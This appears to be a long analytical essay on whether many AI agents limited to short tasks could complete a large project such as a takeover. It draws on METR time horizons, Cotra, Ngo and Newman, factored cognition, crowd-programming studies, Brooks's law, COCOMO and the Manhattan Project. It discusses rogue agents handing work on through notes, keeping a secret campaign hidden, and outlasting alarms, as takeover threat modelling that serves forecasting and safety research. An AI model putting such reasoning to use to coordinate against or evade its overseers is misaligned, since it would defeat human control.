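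Defenders partly determine how many steps allow only one attempt. A failed login normally has no consequences for the attacker, so an agent can keep trying, and ten tries with a 50% chance each give a 99.9% chance of getting in. If the first failure set off an alarm and the owner shut the system down, the attacker's chance would be only 50%. Good alarms may therefore do more against large numbers of mediocre agents than measures that make each attempt somewhat harder.

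An attacker may also be able to avoid steps that allow only one attempt by moving slowly, testing each method on unimportant targets, or withdrawing before anyone notices. An open seizure of power seems unlikely to avoid all such steps, though.

### Problems that may be inherently serial

A project's depth depends on the method used, and a better method may have a shorter chain. Someone who adds up 1,000 numbers one at a time does 999 additions in a row. Many people adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs and so on, would finish in ten rounds. This raises the question of whether there are problems that no method can shorten in this way.

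Liu and colleagues use a definition from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They count a problem as parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and as inherently serial otherwise. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. If the number of layers grew with the square of the logarithm, the circuit would need about 400 layers, while a method that handled the items one by one would need a million.

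The strongest candidates for inherently serial problems are the P-complete problems. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be converted into it with little computation. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates on given inputs. Evaluating the gates one by one is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead to the output.

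If someone found a fast parallel method for any one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one. Most researchers in the field believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it. Any claim that a particular P-complete problem is inherently serial therefore depends on that belief being correct.

From this starting point, Liu and colleagues propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important machine learning tasks, including reasoning and decision making, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. They prove that in certain specially constructed decision problems, finding even approximately optimal choices is inherently serial. They also cite mathematics benchmarks on which a model did better with one longer chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several shorter ones, for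 the same total amount of text. These benchmarks test single questions that one model can answer in one sitting, so they provide little evidence about projects.

The theory limits projects less than the term "inherently serial" might suggest. It deals with the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may cover most cases in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The definition is also so strict that a problem would still count as inherently serial if many processors could cut a million steps to a thousand, which would be an enormous gain in any real project. Nobody has shown that any part of a takeover, or of any other large human undertaking, has this mathematical form.

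An inherently serial problem can still be divided into short pieces. In the circuit value problem, each step evaluates a single gate, and a list of the values calculated so far is a complete record of the state. Workers who knew only how to evaluate one gate could pass the list along and solve a problem of any length. If many problems are inherently serial, large numbers of agents will often take longer than hoped, but that doesn't prevent agents with short horizons from finishing.

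The clearest case of takeover steps that must be done in sequence is probably a contest with an opponent, where the right move depends on how the other side responded to the last one. Agents could prepare for every possible response, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the opponent has three plausible responses in each round, there are 19,683 possible sequences after nine rounds, few enough for 30,000 agents to take one each. After twenty rounds there are about 3.5 billion. In practice the agents would prepare for the likeliest responses a few rounds ahead, as human planners do, and then wait to see what happened.

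### Thinking and waiting

Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. For AI agents, the equivalent of faster sequential processing is a faster model. If the 1,000-hour chain consisted entirely of thinking, copies running at 50 times human speed, as in AI 2027, would finish it in 20 hours.

A takeover would also involve waiting. Suppose that 600 hours of the chain are thinking and 400 are waiting for deliveries, construction or other people's decisions. Agents that think ten times as fast as humans would need 460 hours, and agents that think 50 times as fast would need 412. Amdahl's law applies here too, with waiting as the serial part, so faster thinking could not bring the total below 400 hours.

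More agents can sometimes cut the time spent waiting for people. If each person an agent contacts has a 10% chance of replying within a day, then contacting 20 people gives an 88% chance of at least one reply that day. This doesn't help when the agents need a particular person, such as a minister whose signature is required. Waits for physical processes are usually harder to shorten, although paying for a faster supplier or a different method may help.

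Waiting does not require a long horizon. An agent can write a note about what to do when a delivery arrives, then stop, and a new agent can take over weeks later. A campaign could therefore last for years and consist only of short tasks, if the notes were good enough.

The longer a secret campaign lasts, the more time people have to notice it. If the chance of discovery were a constant 0.1% each day, the campaign would have a 69% chance of staying hidden for a year and a 33% chance of staying hidden for three years. Copies that think faster would not improve those odds if building factories took up most of the three years. The odds would matter much less in Greenblatt's story, where people willingly build the factories for the AIs and only the AIs' intentions have to stay secret.

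## The argument over whether long projects are collections of short tasks

The formulas for work and depth take the size of a project's pieces as given. People who have run large software projects, or watched AI agents attempt them, disagree about how small those pieces can be. Their estimates range from eight hours to 100 person-years for the longest task an AI system must handle before it can take on a project of any size.

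### Why longer projects may be easier to divide

Ajeya Cotra put the figure at about 80 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026. In January she had predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, two and a half months after Anthropic had released a model with a horizon of about five. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the number literally. But the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six tries, and four of them every time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

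She wondered whether the measure would start to break down at that length, because how easily a task can be divided depends on its length. Her first example was a one-hour task, such as finding out why a single test fails, which is nearly impossible to divide because the right next step depends on everything that came before and on the exact state of the code. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to split, but its parts affect each other. Whoever writes the game's rules needs to know how the graphics work, for example, so one person working for a day would probably be fastest.

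A month-long task is much easier to divide. Even somebody working alone might write a design document and a list of remaining jobs. A team could finish sooner by having one person build a shop's checkout page while another builds its inventory screen. Teams nearly always can and should split work that takes several person-years. Cotra could think of few tasks that inherently take a year, though a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture might be one. Most software projects of many person-months seemed to her more like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

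If an extreme version of this view is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend a working week dividing up the current goal, and other agents would each carry out one piece. All of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Even on projects with a lot of formal tracking, people benefit from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that the tracking software doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without that sense could do it might itself take two months. Still, agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation than a human team would tolerate. She thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

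Her two-month example shows where the argument is weakest. Two months of planning is about 330 working hours, so agents limited to 80 hours could do every piece of the six-month project and still be unable to divide it up. They could try dividing the planning as well. If planning always took a third as long as the work it covered, planning the 330 hours of planning would take 110 hours, and planning that would take 37, which is under their limit. But nobody knows whether the ratio holds from one layer to the next, and each extra layer puts the planners further from the code, where they would discover that they had divided the work in the wrong place.

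Employees who build a checkout page in three weeks usually stay for the next job. Companies have shown that they can divide large projects among people who remember the last several months, but this is weaker evidence that they could do the same with workers who forget everything after each piece.

### How long is long enough?

An earlier version of the argument set a much higher threshold. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing AI systems with people who have limited time. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-day AGI would beat them at negotiating business deals or developing new apps.

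Ngo's scale more or less ends at a year, because he thought a one-year AGI would have to beat humans at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer, but he wrote that they could almost always "be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context", even though that context often helps humans. A working year is 25 times Cotra's 80 hours. Ngo also listed supervising large projects among the abilities of a one-month AGI, so he would probably not expect Cotra's managers to cope with only two weeks' worth of ability.

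A reader of Ngo's post disputed the example from mathematics, where finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part. The reader guessed that running an average undergraduate's reasoning at vastly superhuman speed might produce an artificial mathematician who could solve one-year problems, but doubted it would produce one who could solve fifty-year problems.

At the other extreme, a reader of Redwood Research's blog found it hard to imagine an AI that could do eight-hour tasks but nothing longer. The reader reasoned that once agents can handle tasks of a certain length, an agent in charge should be able to split any project into pieces that other agents can manage, and tentatively guessed that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. METR's benchmark figure is already at least twice that. But OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of real four-to-eight-hour research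 tasks unaided, so even if the guess is right, the agents can't yet do eight-hour pieces reliably.

Dependability matters for Cotra's figure too, because her argument is about agents that can do 80-hour tasks "consistently". If that means an 80% success rate, their 50% horizon would be four to six times as long, or 320 to 480 hours, by the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. That is 20 to 30 times METR's 16 hours.

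Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, that an AI would need to automate coding. In spring 2026 he cut his median estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A single new model changed the figure by a factor of three, which suggests that the earlier estimate rested on little evidence.

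### Other ways to measure how hard a task is

If long tasks are collections of short ones, the time one person would take is a poor measure of their difficulty. Cotra's colleague at METR, Tom Cunningham, gives the example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might need ten hours, but 300 readers splitting the pages could do it in a minute or two. He proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team of humans would need. Solo time and team time have been very similar on METR's tasks so far, because few of them take longer than 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer projects.

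If AI progress is steady in team time, it would speed up in solo time. Suppose, for illustration, that a task that takes one person 20 hours also takes a team 20 hours, while a project that takes one person 2,000 hours takes a team 160. An agent whose horizon grew from 20 to 160 hours in team time would have gone through three doublings. In solo time, its horizon would have grown a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. Cotra thought that, if Cunningham is right, growth in solo time should start to accelerate at about the present horizon length, and this made her unwilling to put an upper limit on software abilities at the end of 2026.

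A commenter on Greenblatt's post about easily checked software tasks proposed another definition. A task's horizon would be the shortest time each person could spend on it if an unlimited supply of people were available to get it done. With a set of tests and an existing program to copy, each person could fix one failing test and leave. The commenter therefore thought that some projects Greenblatt had described as months or years of work had a horizon of a few days or a week by this definition. Finding security weaknesses also seemed to divide well, because different people can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

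Greenblatt broadly agreed but wanted a limit on the labour. Without one, a large enough group could succeed without understanding the task by trying every answer, as long as it could recognise the right one. His test is whether an AI has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for, say, a week before being replaced, and whose total labour is at most about 100 times what the task would normally take. A campaign that would normally take 100 person-years could therefore use up to about 10,000. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, roughly estimated to do 360 person-years of work a day, would take about four weeks to do that much.

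Team time roughly tracks a project's serial depth, because with enough people, the only limit on speed is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The commenter's T tracks the longest indivisible piece, plus some time for each newcomer to read what the others left. The table shows how much the measures can differ. The figures for *Anna Karenina* are roughly Cunningham's, and the rest are invented.

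| Project | Solo time | Team time | Shortest workable T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the horses in *Anna Karenina* | 10 hours | A minute or two | A minute or two |
| One chain of 1,000 one-hour steps | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | One hour, plus reading |
| 200 such chains side by side | 200,000 hours | 1,000 hours | One hour, plus reading |
| 200 jobs of 1,000 hours, each of which needs the same person throughout | 200,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

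The last two projects differ only in T. Team time therefore helps estimate how soon a campaign could finish, while T is a better guide to whether short-horizon agents could finish it at all. A factory that takes three years to build has a long team time, but much of that is waiting, and the longest stretch of work that any one person has to complete may be fairly short.

No benchmark exists for either replacement. METR can time a person doing a task, but timing a large team on the same task would cost far more, and testing T would mean repeating a project with shorter and shorter shifts until it failed. Greenblatt also thinks AIs are already extremely good at absorbing a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly, so an AI might manage with a shorter T than a human could.

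If AI can have large effects while working over short horizons, the commenter expected it to do best on work that divides easily and resembles its training, to learn less on the job, and to need close human involvement for longer. There would probably also be less reason to worry about its goals early on. To take over, such agents would have to manage without the human help that, on this view, they would still need for ordinary work.

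### What people learn between tasks

Steve Newman, a programmer who helped build Google Docs, argued in late 2025 that large projects need abilities that small ones don't. His Second Thoughts post *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes two projects he helped lead.

The smaller project took about one person-year. In 2005 Newman and two friends spent four months building the first version of Writely, a web-based word processor that later became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server that stored documents, Claudia Carpenter designed the toolbar and other controls, and Sam Schillace built the page that connected them. The work wasn't easy, and Newman had to find a way to synchronise changes when several people were editing the same document. But each of them could keep the whole system in mind, and they dealt with problems as they came up without worrying much about later consequences.

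The larger was Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, which made a system for searching the records that complex web applications produce. Dozens of engineers worked on it over ten years, for a total of roughly 100 person-years. Newman says he could never have managed it in 2005. He relied on what he had learned from large projects at Google and on skills he picked up at Scalyr.

Scalyr ran on thousands of servers, so fixing its faults one at a time would have been impractical. The engineers had to notice patterns among the faults and find a single safe change that would prevent a category of them. They also had to find subtle causes of slowness in searches that ran across thousands of servers in a fraction of a second. Recording everything would have produced an unmanageable amount of data, so they had to judge which few points in the system to monitor.

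Setting strategy was even harder. Partway through, the company lost its largest customer and struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, it decided that its real advantage was handling large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. It then spent several years building on that advantage in steps small enough for the team to manage, while looking for early ways to test the plan's assumptions.

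Newman argues that such projects don't split neatly into tasks because he understands the problem slightly better after finishing each piece. He may find a handy way to test something, or get one of many small hints that eventually make him rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does the piece and then loses its memory, that learning is lost. Newman also lists abilities that he thought AI lacked: picking out the relevant details from a great many, learning skills specific to one project, and noticing where the team keeps getting stuck.

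Good notes might preserve some of this, since some of Newman's examples seem to depend more on reading than on remembering. One skill he describes is spotting a pattern in a report of last month's faults, and an agent could read that report and every earlier one in seconds. If twenty agents each recorded that the same part of the design had been awkward to work with, another agent could find all twenty notes. But each agent would first have to recognise the awkwardness as worth recording, and even an experienced engineer often can't say what is bothering them until much later.

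The strategic decision is a stronger example. It took months, there was no test for whether it was right, and the people making it needed to know both the technology and the market. A takeover would need decisions like this, perhaps only a few, and thirty thousand competent workers wouldn't make up for getting them wrong.

Newman's evidence comes from one person's career, and Scalyr's leaders were human, so his experience can't show what AI workers might do in a different kind of organisation. He partly accepts this, saying that faster progress could come from unexpected breakthroughs, including ways to make AI's superhuman strengths compensate for its weaknesses. His disagreement with Cotra is also smaller than it looks. She expects dividing projects into short tasks to work for many software projects but doubts that it will fully work, while he asks what it would take to run every kind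 of project without humans.

Cotra's own view on that question, in an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, is closer to his. She imagined giant teams of agents replacing all humans in AI research and engineering, and thought the agents would probably "get catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. Since the agents in this scenario have as much labour as they want, something else must be stopping them. She didn't say exactly what, though in the March post she named judgment and creativity in research as abilities in which AI still trailed people.

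She was far from certain about it. Agents could already run for a long time, start other agents and write notes to each other, so everything needed might already exist. Perhaps tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, would advance AI research a little over several years. She called the point at which machines can make any progress in a field without people "adequacy", and wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already passed it. It would be hard to tell whether it had, because no company would hand its research over to barely adequate AIs.

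Models have improved since she wrote this, but METR's November 2026 update suggests that judgment is still a weak point. Rogue agents without human help wouldn't need to advance AI research, but they would have to be adequate at everything their campaign depended on, including keeping their own servers running.

### The older dispute over factored cognition

Safety researchers argued about the same issue years before agents could do useful work. In the 2010s Paul Christiano wanted to train AI systems on problems too hard for a person to judge directly. He proposed dividing difficult thinking among many people who each have only a little time. One person receives a question, splits it into smaller questions, passes those to others who may do the same, and combines the answers. Researchers later called the general idea factored cognition.

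In theory the method is very powerful. Suppose each person works for one hour in total and passes on ten smaller questions, with five levels of delegation. About 111,000 people then do 111,000 hours of work, or roughly 55 person-years, and the longest chain takes at most six hours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that splitting work into short tasks would solve the hardest problems, because he thought deep insight couldn't be divided that way. A physicist who develops a new theory has spent years forming the concepts needed to see the right questions. Yudkowsky didn't think any number of people who each saw a fragment for a short time would form those concepts. The person directing them would also have only an hour, and so couldn't ask questions that take a year of study to think of.

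A commenter on Ngo's post gave a more everyday example from the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over how the device worked, the commenter had developed a set of concepts with many connections between them. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, the commenter could immediately list the good and bad effects and some ways to reduce the bad ones, but only because of that earlier work. The commenter thought language models would never be able to do research like this without new breakthroughs in algorithms. Ngo replied that a month of original research on lidar simply needs a one-month AGI.

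Successes such as writing a C compiler, which Cotra cites, don't settle this dispute. Compilers are well understood and much has been written about them, so agents trained on that writing can start with concepts that others have already formed, whereas the lidar designer had to invent new ones. Much of a takeover might resemble the compiler, since people have long run companies, broken into computers and persuaded each other, and have written about all of it. A campaign that needed a new weapon, or a way round a defence nobody had met before, would be closer to the lidar.

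Factored cognition was also a harder test than anything today's agents face. The commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that the old proposals involved much shorter stretches of work, tasks that were much harder to divide, and much larger slowdowns. An agent with a two-day horizon has far more time to understand a problem before splitting it than a person with an hour. That probably makes more problems divisible, but some may still not be.

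### What the disagreement means in years

The date when short-horizon agents could take on a very large project shifts by years depending on the answer. The table shows how many times METR's 16-hour horizon must double to reach each length. The time columns are based on a doubling every four months, roughly the recent rate, or every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025.

| Longest piece the agents must handle | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
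|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 80 hours (Cotra) | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| One person-year (Ngo) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 person-years (Newman) | 13.6 | 4.5 years | 7.9 years |

Newman did a similar calculation in 2025. Starting from a two-hour horizon, he counted about 16 doublings to 100 person-years, which AI would reach at the beginning of 2035 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in the early 2030s if it doubled every four. He expected full competence to take a few years beyond the 2035 date, and warned that the estimates rested on "a single graph from a single study". Since then, the measured horizon has doubled about three times in well under a year.

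If the faster rate held from May 2026, agents would have reached the 40-hour line in about October, which is consistent with Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the newest models. But that date is for a 50% chance of success. Requiring an 80% chance adds eight to ten months at the faster rate to every row of the table.

The starting point is also uncertain. Starting from two and a half hours, roughly what OpenAI's records of real work imply, adds about 11 months at the faster rate. That makes little difference to the 100-person-year row but triples the time to reach 40 hours.

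The growth rate is also unlikely to stay constant. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow so fast. Cunningham's conjecture suggests the opposite, that solo time will grow faster as tasks get longer.

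The calculation also assumes that difficulty grows with length in the same way for every kind of work. In a note for METR, Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no relation between the price of paid freelance software jobs and a model's chance of completing them. Price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes, and Kwa didn't know why there was no relation. If the longest piece of a takeover required looking at a screen, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter, the agents would need five to seven more doublings, or about two years at the faster rate.

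The least certain number is the length of the longest indivisible piece of a takeover. Nobody has measured it, and 40 hours is only an example. If it were one person-year, agents would reach it almost two years after they reached 40 hours, with the length of task they can complete doubling every four months. Doubling every seven months instead would delay the 40-hour date by only four months.

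## What human projects show about dividing work

The best clues to the length of a takeover's longest indivisible piece come from how people divide other kinds of work. Researchers have split jobs into pieces of a few minutes to see what goes wrong, and records of large projects show how much time adding people saved.

### Ten minutes per person

In the autumn of 2018, a group working with Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles by relay. Under the rules described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, and then a player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and each would have taken one of the players 20 to 90 minutes alone. According to Ought's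 *Progress update* (2018), the software enforced the time limit but did not require players to divide the problem into parts, so they could use their ten minutes as they liked.

The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person given that long for each might have solved most of them. But the volunteers spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five players. The experiment also had no comparison group. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working alone, and Goldhaber later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

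The individual failures are more informative than the total. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours in total on one puzzle. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code was wrong, and it was still wrong when the last player finished. The website showed them that an answer was wrong but not where the error was, and no player could search the whole program in their ten minutes. On another puzzle, the website rejected 13 attempts whose answer was off by only about one hundred-millionth.

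One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading one took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began marking which notes later readers could skip, and others spent their turns tidying the document.

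Fuller notes are not always better, though. Goldhaber cites an experiment in which people passed on strategies for improving a simple tool. When they also passed on theories of why it worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged them from trying things.

The reading problem shrinks quickly as stints get longer. Ten minutes of reading used up a relay player's whole turn but would take about 1% of a 16-hour stint. The hidden bug is more worrying for long chains of agents, because dozens of fresh readers missed it.

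### Programming in microtasks

In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues took the planning away from the workers too. Their website, CrowdCode, divides a small program into jobs such as writing part of one function, writing one test or reviewing someone else's contribution. The software creates the jobs as the program develops, because nobody can list in advance which bugs will need fixing. A worker sees one function or test at a time and has ten minutes to work on it.

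Two crowds of developers, one of six and one of eight, spent five-hour sessions working on the core of a simple drawing program. The researchers had already specified its four main functions and the kinds of data those functions would handle. The developers completed 1,008 microtasks, most of them in under five minutes, but neither crowd finished. To make the programs pass a hidden set of tests, the researchers had to change or add code equal to about 6% of what one crowd had written and 37% of what the other had.

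In 44 hours of submitted work, the developers wrote 490 lines of program code and 2,920 lines of tests. Reviewing took 37% of the time. Every contributor also had to work out the current state of a function before changing it. Some misunderstandings came from dividing the work. One worker would write tests from a function's description while another wrote the code, and the two sometimes read the description differently. Workers who listed the cases to test listed too many, because other people would have to write the tests.

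In a later experiment with a comparison group, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza gave 28 developers just under three and a half hours to build parts of an online shop. Fourteen worked alone in the ordinary way, and the others formed two crowds of seven. The people working alone got an average of 5.3 of the 39 required behaviours right, and the crowds averaged 29.5. A crowd of seven therefore got about as much done as five or six people working alone. A panel that didn't know which group had written which code rated the quality of both groups' code about the same.

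Newcomers also became useful sooner. The microtask developers finished their first piece of work after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 for those working alone, though their first pieces were much smaller. Only 54% of the code that the crowds submitted was still in the program at the end.

That is a modest penalty for dividing work so finely, though the comparison probably makes the crowds look better than they were. The people working alone had to use a remote connection that may have slowed them down, and two crowds are a small sample. More importantly, Aghayi and LaToza didn't count the work of designing the program so that it would split into microtasks, which is the planning overhead that worried Cotra.

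### Fixed plans and changing plans

The microtask workers were interchangeable, but crowds of specialists can take on larger jobs. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired experts online and used software to manage a planned sequence of tasks and handoffs between them. To test the method, they gave rough sketches of web applications to six teams, 22 experts in all, and asked for working prototypes. According to slides from the Stanford HCI Group, teams with a planned sequence needed 13 hours of work on average, while self-managed teams needed almost 24. The slowest planned team used fewer hours than the fastest self-managed one.

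Melissa Valentine, one of the researchers, told Stanford Bio-X that each team needed defined roles, a leader and an understanding of how its work fitted into the whole. The planned teams therefore had a structure that relay players and microtask workers lacked.

Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine were more pessimistic in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They studied 22 workers in six teams who used workflows of this kind to build websites. The workflows helped people coordinate but often stopped them from adapting the plan when circumstances changed. They argued that complex work always needs such adaptation, so fixed workflows may be unable to support it however well they are designed.

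Dividing work into a sequence of steps can make it hard to adapt when something changes, according to study notes on the learning site 1Cademy. If somebody early in the sequence drops out, everyone after them has to wait for a replacement, and an early design decision may turn out not to suit a later step (*Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies*). Workers also tend to think about their own step instead of the final product, and may be unable to switch to a better option even when they see one (*Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*).

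The two sets of results are compatible. Planning the division of work in advance saved a lot of labour on a prototype that took a few days and involved familiar steps. It works less well when the job keeps changing, as a takeover attempt would because people would react to it. AI managers could redraw the plan after every step, which would be far too expensive with human managers. But the AI managers would still need to understand the whole project well enough to redraw the plan well.

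### Why adding people can make a project later

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Its best-known sentence, now called Brooks's law, is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

His example is a job of twelve person-months that three people should finish in four months. They complete the first quarter a month late. If they misjudged only that quarter, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs four and a half people and hires two more. One of the original three spends a month training the newcomers while the other two do two person-months of work. After that month, at least seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month to go, so they will still miss the deadline. They also lose time redividing the work five ways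 and testing the result.

Each worker needs training only once, but the time each worker spends communicating grows with the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them. Three people have 3 links, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225. If each pair needs to talk for ten minutes a week, each person in a team of 50 would spend about eight hours a week talking. In a team of 241, talking would take up the whole 40-hour week.

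Large organisations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. If thirty thousand workers all had to coordinate with each other, there would be about 450 million links between them. If they worked in groups of ten, with a manager for each group, a manager for every ten managers and so on, and only the members of a group and their manager had to talk, there would be fewer than 200,000. But information may then have to pass through several managers to get from one part of the organisation to another, and each may leave out something important.

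Lecture slides from the University of Michigan overstate Brooks's view by describing software engineering as "non-partitionable". He estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined replacing its staff with ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as an average one, and assumed that needing less communication would make them another seven times as productive. They would still have taken ten years, so he concluded that a system of that size needed a large team despite the waste. To reduce that waste, he proposed that a few people design the whole system and many others build it.

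The slides also give Brooks's figure for programmers' output, about 1,200 finished lines a year. A person working at the rate of LaToza's microtask workers would write about 22,000 lines of program code in a working year. Better languages and tools explain some of the difference. But Brooks's figure also covers design, testing and fixing the complete system, and microtask experiments leave out much of that work.

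Teams can do better than the same number of people working separately. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* describes an online experiment in which 47 teams of up to 32 people mapped reports of a natural disaster. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but the largest teams still did better than an equal number of independent workers because they collaborated more.

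### How long a 100-person-year project takes

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, measured these effects across many projects. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, published in 1981, used data from 63 software projects. It estimates the schedule in months as

2.5 × (effort in person-months)^0.35

for projects of middling difficulty. The exponent is 0.38 for small teams doing familiar work and 0.32 for projects with tight technical constraints. All three are close to one third, so the schedule grows roughly as the cube root of the effort, and a project with eight times the work takes about twice as long.

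For a project of 100 person-years, or 1,200 person-months, the middle formula gives a schedule of about 30 months with an average staff of 40. The other two give 24 and 37 months. These are normal schedules, not minimums, but Boehm found that almost no project finished in less than three-quarters of the estimated time, however many people worked on it.

| Effort | Normal schedule | Shortest plausible schedule | Average staff on the normal schedule |
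|---|---|---|---|
| 10 person-years | 13 months | 10 months | 9 |
| 100 person-years | 30 months | 22 months | 40 |
| 1,000 person-years | 67 months | 50 months | 179 |

The shortest schedule resembles a project's serial depth. At 167 working hours a month, 22 months is about 3,700 hours, so a 200,000-hour project could run at most about 54 times as fast as one person working alone. With the hypothetical depth of 1,000 hours, the limit was 200 times as fast.

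Not all of those 3,700 hours have to be worked in sequence. Some go to hiring and training, and some to communication, which better organisation might reduce. People also work only about a quarter of the hours in a week. Agents working around the clock at human speed would get through 3,700 hours in about five months, and faster agents would need less time. The formula therefore describes the limits on human teams better than the limits on agents.

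### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of what a government can do by adding labour. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested the first bomb 35 months later, in July 1945. Employment peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944. If it averaged 70,000, which is a rough guess, the project took about 200,000 person-years.

COCOMO's fastest formula predicts that a software project of that size would take 23 years. The Manhattan Project took less than three, partly because about two-thirds of its workers at the peak were construction workers. Construction work is easy to divide, and most of those workers did not need to understand each other's jobs. By some estimates, around 600,000 people worked on the project in total, so the average person stayed for about four months. Handing most jobs over to new people clearly did little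 harm.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work so that people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. Many of the operators at the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee were young women who had recently left high school. They watched dials and adjusted controls without knowing what the plant produced. In a contest, they outproduced a group of scientists on the same machines, reportedly because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small changes in the readings.

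Compartments worked less well for people who had to solve new problems. At the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole project at regular meetings. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group doing calculations there, got permission to tell its young technicians what the numbers were for. In a 1975 talk, he recalled that the group had done three problems in the nine months before he told them and nine in the three months after. The technicians also reorganised their work in that time, and the figures come from Feynman's memory alone.

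Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Most of the money went to the production plants, and for much of the last year the laboratory was waiting for them to deliver enough material. Groves had tried to shorten that wait by building plants before the research behind them was complete and by paying for several production methods at once, since nobody knew which would work. This was expensive, but it allowed steps that would normally follow each other to happen at the same time.

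Handling surprises still required people who understood the whole project. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos learned that one of its main designs would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around another within weeks. He and Groves each stayed in charge for almost the entire project. A series of well-briefed successors might have been able to do their jobs, but nobody tested that. The longest indivisible pieces of work were probably in those few jobs rather than in the 200,000 person-years beneath them.

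By the same rough arithmetic, Anthropic's 30,000 agents could supply 200,000 person-years in about a year and a half. But software agents could not have poured the concrete or operated the machinery, so the comparison applies mostly to desk work, which was a small share of the labour.

### Small teams against strong opponents

Some secret operations need far less labour. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. The security company Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers about six months, or 2.5 to 5 person-years, not counting managers and testers. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, another security company, estimated ten people over two to three years, or 20 to 30 person-years. Both estimates are inferred from the code. The American and Israeli governments are widely believed to be responsible, but neither has officially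 acknowledged the operation.

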